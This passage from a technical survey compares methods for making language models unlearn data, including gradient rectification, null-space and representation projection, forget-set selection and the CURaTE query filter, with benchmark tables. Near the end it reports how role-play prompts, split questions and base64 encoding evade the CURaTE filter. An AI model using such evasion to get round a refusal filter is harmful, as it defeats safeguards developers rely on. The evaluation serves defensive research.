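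*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* comes closer to separating the effects. Its framework, Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), labels the words in each forget text as unwanted or general. The labels can come from ChatGPT or from a small language model that predicts each word in turn with that word hidden. Words it predicts correctly count as general.

When the researchers used NPO to remove ten TOFU authors, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74%, and the model also got worse at predicting the general words, which the training had not targeted. Adding a cross-entropy loss on the general words kept those predictions stable and slowed the fall in utility. The general words in the forget text provided some protection here, though TOFU's retained answers are close in form to its forgotten ones.

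TIF then replaces NPO with a loss on the unwanted word's logit. NPO lowers a word's probability, which training can also achieve by raising the logits of other words, and the researchers blame this for some of the remaining damage. The resulting objective uses only forget data. On MUSE, however, it failed without a retain set:

| Knowledge to keep | Original | TIF, forget data only | TIF with retain loss |
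|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News | 54.6 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| MUSE-Books | 69.4 | 0.0 | 42.1 |

The model also scored zero on questions about the forgotten texts, so it had probably stopped giving sensible answers. The researchers attribute the collapse to MUSE's large forget sets. The retain loss restored much of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, but on the news articles it also left most of the unwanted knowledge in place. The score for that knowledge fell only from 63.7 to 54.7, compared with 31.7 after retraining.

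TIF and SHRED both train on the ordinary words in the forget text, but only TIF collapsed on MUSE without retain data. SHRED's fixed targets may explain the difference, since Yüce and colleagues also found that the forget loss made a large difference even with perfect token labels. But TIF and SHRED also pick their tokens differently, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

### Forgetting only what the text states

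Relying on forget text also limits what SHRED can remove. On WMDP's computer security questions, it lowered accuracy by only three to five points without seriously lowering MMLU scores. For 46% of the questions, Hu and colleagues found at least one important word from the correct answer in the forget documents. Of the five matches they read closely, only one reflected real shared knowledge. In another, the word "address" referred to a network address in the document and a memory address in the question.

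From this they estimate that the documents contain the answers to only 10% to 15% of the questions, although five examples are very few to base this on. RMU lowers WMDP accuracy much further because it disrupts the model's knowledge of the whole subject, including knowledge that the forget documents never contained. When the knowledge is hazardous, some of that wider forgetting is intended, so a developer who has only a sample of the dangerous material may find SHRED too narrow.

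Targeting only a few tokens could also leave traces of the unwanted knowledge. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) raises this concern about its own token-level method, which improved forgetting by up to 32.6% compared with targeting whole texts. Hu and colleagues tested for such traces by retraining unlearned models on 40 of TOFU's 400 forget examples. The average probability of the forgotten answers rose by 0.15 after SHRED, 0.47 after NPO and 0.67 after RMU, compared with 0.05 in the retrained reference model, which had not learned the answers before.

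### Leaving outliers out of the forget set

A developer can also reduce collateral forgetting by choosing which examples to unlearn. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found that models lost more utility when their internal representations of the forget examples were more spread out. Neither the model's confidence in the examples nor the similarity of their gradients predicted the drop in utility well.

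UPCORE therefore removes the outliers before unlearning. It takes the second-to-last layer's activations at the last token of each forget question and runs an isolation forest, a standard outlier-detection algorithm, on them. The algorithm repeatedly chooses one activation dimension at random and splits the examples at a random value along it. Unusual examples end up alone after fewer splits, and UPCORE drops the most unusual 10%.

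Patil and colleagues sorted short factual prompts into seven topics, used one as the retain set and unlearned each of the other six separately from Llama-3.1-8B. UPCORE does not replace retain data, since all of these runs used a retain set. After ten epochs of gradient ascent, the averages were:

| Forget examples used | ROUGE on forget set | ROUGE on neighbouring facts | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
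| Before unlearning | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| All | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE's 90% | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

UPCORE prevented about two thirds of the loss in utility, while dropping random examples prevented little. But the model still lost more than three quarters of its score on neighbouring facts. These results are also from the tenth epoch, when UPCORE performed best. UPCORE raised a combined measure of utility and forgetting over the whole of training only from 0.343 to 0.387, and from 0.135 to 0.147 on trivia questions.

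The examples UPCORE drops still contain unwanted facts, so the method relies on the forgetting spreading to them. It did spread, and ROUGE on those examples fell from 1.00 to 0.053. Patil and colleagues count this as useful transfer within a topic, but ROUGE on neighbouring facts also fell, to 0.190, so much of the effect may be general damage. Kim and colleagues saw hardly any such transfer between facts about the same author. A gentler method that damaged only the forget examples might therefore leave the dropped facts intact.

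### Forgetting what the model never knew

A forget set can also contain facts that the model never learned, for example when a person lists private details without knowing which the model has memorised. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, including such facts mainly increased the damage to the model's knowledge of other authors. Gradient ascent makes the strongest updates on improbable tokens, so it acts on an unknown fact at nearly full strength from the first step.

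Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, which builds the forget set by prompting the model for information about a person. GPT-4o breaks the model's claims into single facts. When a fact mentions something with details of its own, such as a book, CONFS also prompts the model for those details, such as the publication year. GPT-4o turns the results into questions, and the model answers each one five times. CONFS drops a question if too many answers contradict the original claim. It deliberately keeps consistent errors, because the model would also repeat them to users.

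One experiment used gradient ascent, without retain data, to make Llama-2-7B forget 20 TOFU authors. It compared CONFS with the facts planted in the model, questions that a language model wrote from free recall, and questions made with RWKU's procedure.

| Forget set | Facts never planted | Probability, forgotten authors | Probability, retained authors | ROUGE-L, real authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
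| Before unlearning | n/a | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Planted facts | 0% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| RWKU procedure | 68% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Free recall | 91% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Answers about real authors, whom the model knew from pretraining, got steadily worse as the share of unplanted facts in the forget data rose. Answers about the retained invented authors instead suffered most when the model unlearned the planted facts, which exactly matched what it had learned. This may be because it learned the retained and forgotten authors in the same fine-tuning. Unknown facts are therefore one cause of collateral forgetting, but removing them from the forget data does not make gradient ascent safe.

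A separate measurement fits Kim and colleagues' explanation better. The loss on retained authors rose by 0.11 with CONFS, 0.31 with the RWKU procedure and 3.53 with free recall. The cosine similarity between gradients for the unplanted facts and those for the retained authors increased in the same order, from 0.28 to 0.46 to 0.84. It is unclear why free recall raised the loss most when the RWKU procedure lowered the retained authors' probabilities further.

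When Kim and colleagues added a retain loss, the choice between the three constructed forget sets mattered much less for the retained authors. The average probability for these authors was 0.78 with CONFS, 0.77 with the RWKU procedure and 0.76 with free recall.

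## Can the change be confined to the forgotten knowledge?

A better forget set makes harmful updates less likely, but it does not limit what an update can change. To set such a limit, developers can either alter each update so that it doesn't conflict with the retain data, or leave the weights unchanged and have the system refuse questions about the forgotten subject.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

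Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, take the first approach, which they call gradient rectified unlearning. At every step they compare u, the gradient of the unlearning objective, with g_r, the gradient of the retain loss. (For gradient ascent, u is −g_f in the notation of the earlier sections.) Training subtracts ηu from the parameters, so a small step changes the retain loss by about −η⟨u, g_r⟩. If the dot product is zero or positive, the step does not harm the retain data and GRU leaves it alone. If it is negative, GRU removes the conflicting part:

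ũ = u − (⟨u, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²)·g_r

Suppose a model has two parameters, with u = (2, −4) and g_r = (1, 1). The dot product is −2 and ‖g_r‖² is 2, so ũ = (3, −3), which is at right angles to g_r. With η = 0.1, the original step would raise the retain loss by 0.2, and the rectified step leaves it unchanged.

This guarantee does not cover questions outside the retain set. Rectification reduces the rise in loss from 0.4 to 0.3 for a question whose gradient is (0, 1), but increases it from 0.2 to 0.3 for one whose gradient is (−1, 0). This fits Dolgova and Stich's proof that even training on all the retained data can leave errors on other questions that overlap with the forget examples.

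Even within the retain set, GRU protects only an average. It estimates g_r from small batches and smooths the estimate over recent steps, so some retain examples can get worse while others improve. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, set a stricter condition. They prove that a small step leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged, to a first approximation, only if the step is at right angles to all of those examples' gradients. But they calculate these gradients for a small batch of retain examples, so in practice the method protects only that batch.

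The table shows how much GRU helped gradient ascent and NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss. The TOFU task was to make Llama-2-7B forget 20 authors.

| Test | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent: without → with GRU | NPO with retain loss: without → with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, model utility | 0.63 | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| MMLU after unlearning WMDP | 58.1% | 24.7% → 28.5% | 47.2% → 50.3% |
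| MUSE-Books, knowledge to keep | 69.4 | 0.0 → 6.7 | 23.6 → 30.7 |

GRU improved every result, but outside TOFU, most of the damage remained. GRU also caps very large updates, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the cap alone explained the improvement. With ten TOFU authors to forget, gradient ascent had a utility of 0.00 with the cap alone and 0.51 with the full method, so changing the direction of the updates mattered.

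Another of their experiments gave a less favourable result. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget 20 authors, with and without GRU, then blended the unlearned weights with the original ones until the model had 95% of its original utility. The logarithm of forget quality was then −33.9 with GRU and −39.8 without it, compared with −40.5 for the original model and 0 for the retrained reference. By this measure, the model had forgotten very little in either case.

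### Using the other forget examples as retain data

Wang and colleagues also designed a variant, TRU, that needs no retain set, because benchmark retain sets such as TOFU's cover little of what a developer wants to keep.

TRU builds on task vectors. To make one, a developer fine-tunes the model on some text and subtracts the original parameters from the new ones. Adding the vector to the original model teaches it the text, so subtracting the vector should make the model forget it. TRU calculates a vector for each forget example, or for each small batch of them. It uses the other forget examples as a stand-in retain set and removes the part of the vector that would harm the model's performance on them. It then scales the vectors to the same length, averages them and subtracts a multiple of the average from the original parameters.

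Protecting these examples is strange, because the model should forget them too. The scheme can work only if the examples share grammar and other general knowledge with the material worth keeping, while each example's own vector still removes its particular facts. The table shows model utility on TOFU when no method had retain data.

| Method | Phi-1.5, 10 authors | Phi-1.5, 20 authors | Llama-2-7B, 10 authors | Llama-2-7B, 20 authors |
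|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Task vectors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| TRU | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Plain task vectors and gradient ascent left the models unusable in all four settings. NPO, which uses a gentler forget loss, did not. TRU kept the most utility but still lost 16% to 31% of it.

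TOFU is also a favourable test for this design. The forgotten and retained authors have the same kind of profile, so the stand-in examples closely resemble part of what the benchmark measures. If the forget set consisted of virology papers, the stand-ins would be more virology papers, which would do little to preserve knowledge of history or cooking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the stand-in data can still cause harm.

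### Protecting directions in the activations

UUE, the method that *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduced in November 2026, restricts changes to the model's activations instead of its gradients. It inserts an adapter, a square matrix U, into several middle layers. The adapter multiplies the activations that pass through it and starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Let H_R be a matrix whose columns are the activations for the retain text. Any change to the adapter that satisfies

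ΔU·H_R = 0

leaves all of those activations exactly as they were. Such changes make up the null space of the retained activations.

With a large retain set, the exact null space may be empty, because the text uses every direction at least slightly. The researchers therefore calculate the eigenvalues of H_R·H_Rᵀ, which measure how strongly the retain text uses each direction. They permit changes only in directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold γ, which gives

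‖ΔU·H_R‖ ≤ √γ·‖ΔU‖

Lowering γ protects the retain text better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. If the forget text uses only protected directions, the adapter cannot change its activations.

UUE steers the model away from the unwanted answers on the forget text, using only the permitted directions. It first finds activations that would make the model more confident in those answers, then moves the adapter's output towards their opposite. A formula that penalises large changes gives the best change without further training.

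Unlearning can damage knowledge outside the retain set. Suppose activations have three entries and the retain text uses only the first two. The adapter can then erase the third entry without affecting the retain text, but a fact outside the retain set with the activation (0.6, 0, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0, 0) and loses its larger part. The projection concentrates the change in directions that the retain text rarely uses, and uncovered knowledge may depend on those directions. The researchers warn that too weak a penalty on large changes could damage knowledge the retain text does not constrain.

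One experiment tested coverage by reducing the number of WikiText examples in the retain set while Phi-1.5 unlearned two invented authors from the TOFU dataset. The retain set also contained text close to the forgotten subject. Utility and answers about the other authors stayed largely stable at first and got worse once few examples remained, while forgetting hardly changed. However, the experiment varied the amount of one kind of text, not the range of subjects, and half of what it measured was knowledge of invented authors close to the forget set.

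With the full retain set, the method did very well on this small task. ROUGE-L on the retained authors fell only from 0.929 to 0.923, while on the forgotten authors it fell from 0.953 to 0.318. The results on hazardous knowledge were much weaker. For that task, the retain set was WikiText, and the test used MMLU questions with a focus on subjects similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity:

| Model | WMDP biology: before → after | MMLU: before → after |
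|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.5% → 37.0% | 60.8% → 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.2% → 31.6% | 63.1% → 59.0% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 45.2% | 72.6% → 71.0% |

Zephyr lost 12 points on harmless questions related to the forgotten subject. Gaps in the retain set could explain this, since general encyclopedia text contains little specialised biology. But the researchers did not repeat the run with biology in the retain set, and Yi lost much less, which shows that the loss also depends on the model.

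*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to LoRA adapters. It also estimates the protected directions from a sample of harmless text, so it too can fail to protect knowledge that the sample doesn't cover.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal et al., 2026) uses projection to protect earlier forget sets, which a developer can list completely. After each deletion request, the method stores the main directions that the forget text used and keeps later updates out of them. This stops a new request from undoing an old deletion or adding to the damage in those directions. On TOFU and RWKU, models kept more utility over a series of requests with the projection than without it. The projection has no direct effect on other knowledge, which still depends on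 the retain loss.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Most of these experiments test retained knowledge with material similar to the retain set. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, deliberately used different subjects for training and testing. Their method, MRP, deletes a few directions from the activations altogether. At selected layers it multiplies the activations by

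P = I − QᵀQ

where the rows of Q are the directions to delete. To choose them, MRP records activations for 200 forget examples and 200 retain examples. It removes from the forget activations everything that lies in the span of the retain activations, then takes the two main directions of what is left. Training adjusts these directions with a forget loss and a retain loss. Each new request adds two more directions, and the earlier ones stay deleted.

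Wu and colleagues used ScienceQA, a collection of multiple-choice school questions. Llama-2-7B had to forget physics, chemistry, biology and earth science one after another, while keeping language science and social science. For each group of questions they rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and the original model gives 1:

S = (accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (original accuracy − guessing accuracy)

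The final score is S for the retained subjects minus S for the forgotten ones. Suppose guessing gives 30% and the original model scored 70% on both groups. If the model scores 66% on the retained subjects and 34% on the forgotten ones after unlearning, its final score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Complete forgetting with no other loss gives 1, although a model can exceed 1 if it does worse than chance on the forgotten subjects.

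In the mismatched runs, the retain set contained only one of the two subjects and the test used the other. The table shows scores after all four deletions. O3, the best of the earlier methods, stores deletions in a separate adapter and uses a detector to set how strongly the adapter is applied to each query.

| Method | Both subjects in training and test | Trained on language, tested on social science | Trained on social science, tested on language |
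|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | 0.905 | 0.836 | 0.792 |
| O3 | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.675 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.387 | 0.213 | 0.237 |
| NPO | 0.172 | 0.378 | 0.314 |
| RMU | 0.104 | 0.415 | 0.504 |

MRP averaged 0.814 in the mismatched runs and O3 averaged 0.693. Both scored about 0.09 higher with matching data, so MRP was better in both conditions but no less sensitive to the mismatch.

The scores combine forgetting with retained knowledge, so they do not isolate the effect on retained knowledge. NPO and RMU scored higher with the wrong retain data. With MRP, accuracy on the forgotten subjects was about 40% in the mismatched runs, compared with 30% before, so weaker forgetting explains part of its lower score. Retained accuracy is more direct evidence. When the models trained on language science, accuracy on social science fell by less than 5 points with MRP, by around 15 with most other methods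 and by 20 with O3.

This is the clearest sign so far that restricting an update can protect knowledge the retain set leaves out. But the mismatch was mild, because both subjects come from the same collection of school questions and share a format, so either one can teach a model to keep answering multiple-choice questions properly. A retain set of school questions might do much less to preserve a model's ability to give medical advice or write programs.

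### Screening the questions

CURaTE (Bae et al., April 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and places a filter in front of it that compares each query with a list of forget requests. The filter is a sentence embedder, a small model that converts each sentence into a vector.

Ordinary embedders often give similar embeddings to questions that share most of their words but have different answers. Bae and colleagues therefore trained their embedder further on 6,000 general questions from a public dataset, none of them from a forget or retain set. For each question, a language model wrote a paraphrase with the same answer, a similar-looking question with a different answer, and a misleading variant of the paraphrase. This gave 18,000 pairs, a third of which had the same meaning.

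The distance d between two sentences is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Apart from a constant factor, the training loss is

- d² for a pair with the same meaning
- max(0, 0.5 − d)² for a pair with different meanings

A misleading pair with a similarity of 0.9 has a distance of 0.1 and contributes 0.16 to the loss, so training pushes the two sentences apart. Once their distance reaches 0.5, the pair contributes nothing.

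After this training, the developer can process a forget request by storing its embedding. When a user sends a query, CURaTE finds the stored request most similar to it. If the similarity is at least a threshold δ (0.8 or 0.9 in the experiments), the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise, the unmodified model answers. In one test, one stored request was a question about how many films Ingmar Bergman directed. CURaTE refused to give "the total number of movies" he directed but still named his main cinematographers.

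Bae and colleagues had Llama-2-7B forget 20 TOFU authors in three stages and tested it with reworded questions about those authors. The table shows ROUGE-L scores after the last stage. UniErase, the strongest competitor, edits the weights so that the model produces a special refusal token.

| Questions | Before unlearning | NPO | UniErase | CURaTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors | 0.509 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.043 |
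| Retained authors | 0.973 | 0.815 | 0.942 | 0.961 |
| Real authors | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.889 | 0.940 |
| World facts | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.913 |

CURaTE removed more unwanted answers than the other methods and left the scores for real authors and world facts unchanged. On another benchmark, it processed a batch of requests in 0.04 seconds, compared with about three to five minutes for the methods that retrain weights. It added 0.01 seconds to each query.

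### Wrong refusals and missed questions

Across four benchmarks, the filter had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.93, so 10% of the queries it refused were harmless, and it missed 7% of the reworded questions it should have refused.

Most of the wrong refusals are of questions similar to a forget request. When the forget set was TruthfulQA, the score on harmless questions written to resemble it dropped from 0.70 to 0.59. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a general test, fell only from 82.6% to 81.5%, but it declined slightly at every stage. Such losses can only grow as requests accumulate, because adding a request never lowers a query's highest similarity. Bae and colleagues measured how quickly a million stored requests could be searched, but they did not test accuracy at that scale.

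Precision also depends on how many queries concern forgotten material. Suppose one query in 1,000 does, and the filter catches 93% of those while wrongly refusing 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 queries, it would refuse 93 correctly and 999 wrongly.

Lowering the threshold catches more rewordings but refuses more harmless questions. Deliberate evasion is harder to stop. When attackers asked the model to play a role, the filter caught 78% of forbidden questions with δ = 0.8 and 96% with δ = 0.7. When they split a question into pieces, it caught 41% with δ = 0.8 and a little over 65% with δ = 0.7. Encoding the question in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, defeated the filter most of the time. The filter might also miss a question whose answer reveals a forgotten fact if the question doesn't resemble any stored request, because it never examines the answer.

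As Belieni and colleagues point out, the targeted information also stays in the model's parameters, as it does with logit subtraction.

### What each approach needs to know about retained knowledge

| Approach | What the developer must supply | What can go wrong if it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Retain examples with a representative average gradient | Damage to knowledge whose gradient differs from the average |
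| TRU | Nothing beyond the forget set | Damage to knowledge unlike the forget examples |
| Null-space projection | Text that uses every important activation direction | Damage in the directions the text rarely uses |
| MRP | Retain examples to choose the directions and train them | Deletion of directions that other knowledge needs |
| CURaTE | General pairs of similar and different questions, and a suitable threshold | Refusal of harmless questions that resemble a forget request |

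CURaTE also needs counterexamples, but of a different kind. When Bae and colleagues replaced the misleading questions in its training data with random ones, precision fell to 0.58 while recall rose to nearly 1, so the filter refused far too much. The misleading questions act much like nearby retain data, except that they teach a general skill and do not have to concern the forgotten subject. Only the threshold, δ, may need adjusting for a new subject. With δ fixed at 0.8, a score that combines precision and recall ranged from 0.80 on ScienceQA to 0.96 on TOFU.

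The approaches also differ in how easily a developer can find the damage. A projected update can harm any knowledge that the retain sample missed, and nobody will notice until someone asks about that knowledge. With CURaTE, every query gets either the original model's answer or a refusal, so the developer can review the refusals and correct the threshold.

That makes the filter the safer choice for a hosted model when retain data is poor and blocking the answers is enough. The filter offers no protection once the weights are public, and it does not erase personal data from the model. Both goals require changing the weights, and the methods that do this, including SHRED, have not yet been shown to preserve distant knowledge.
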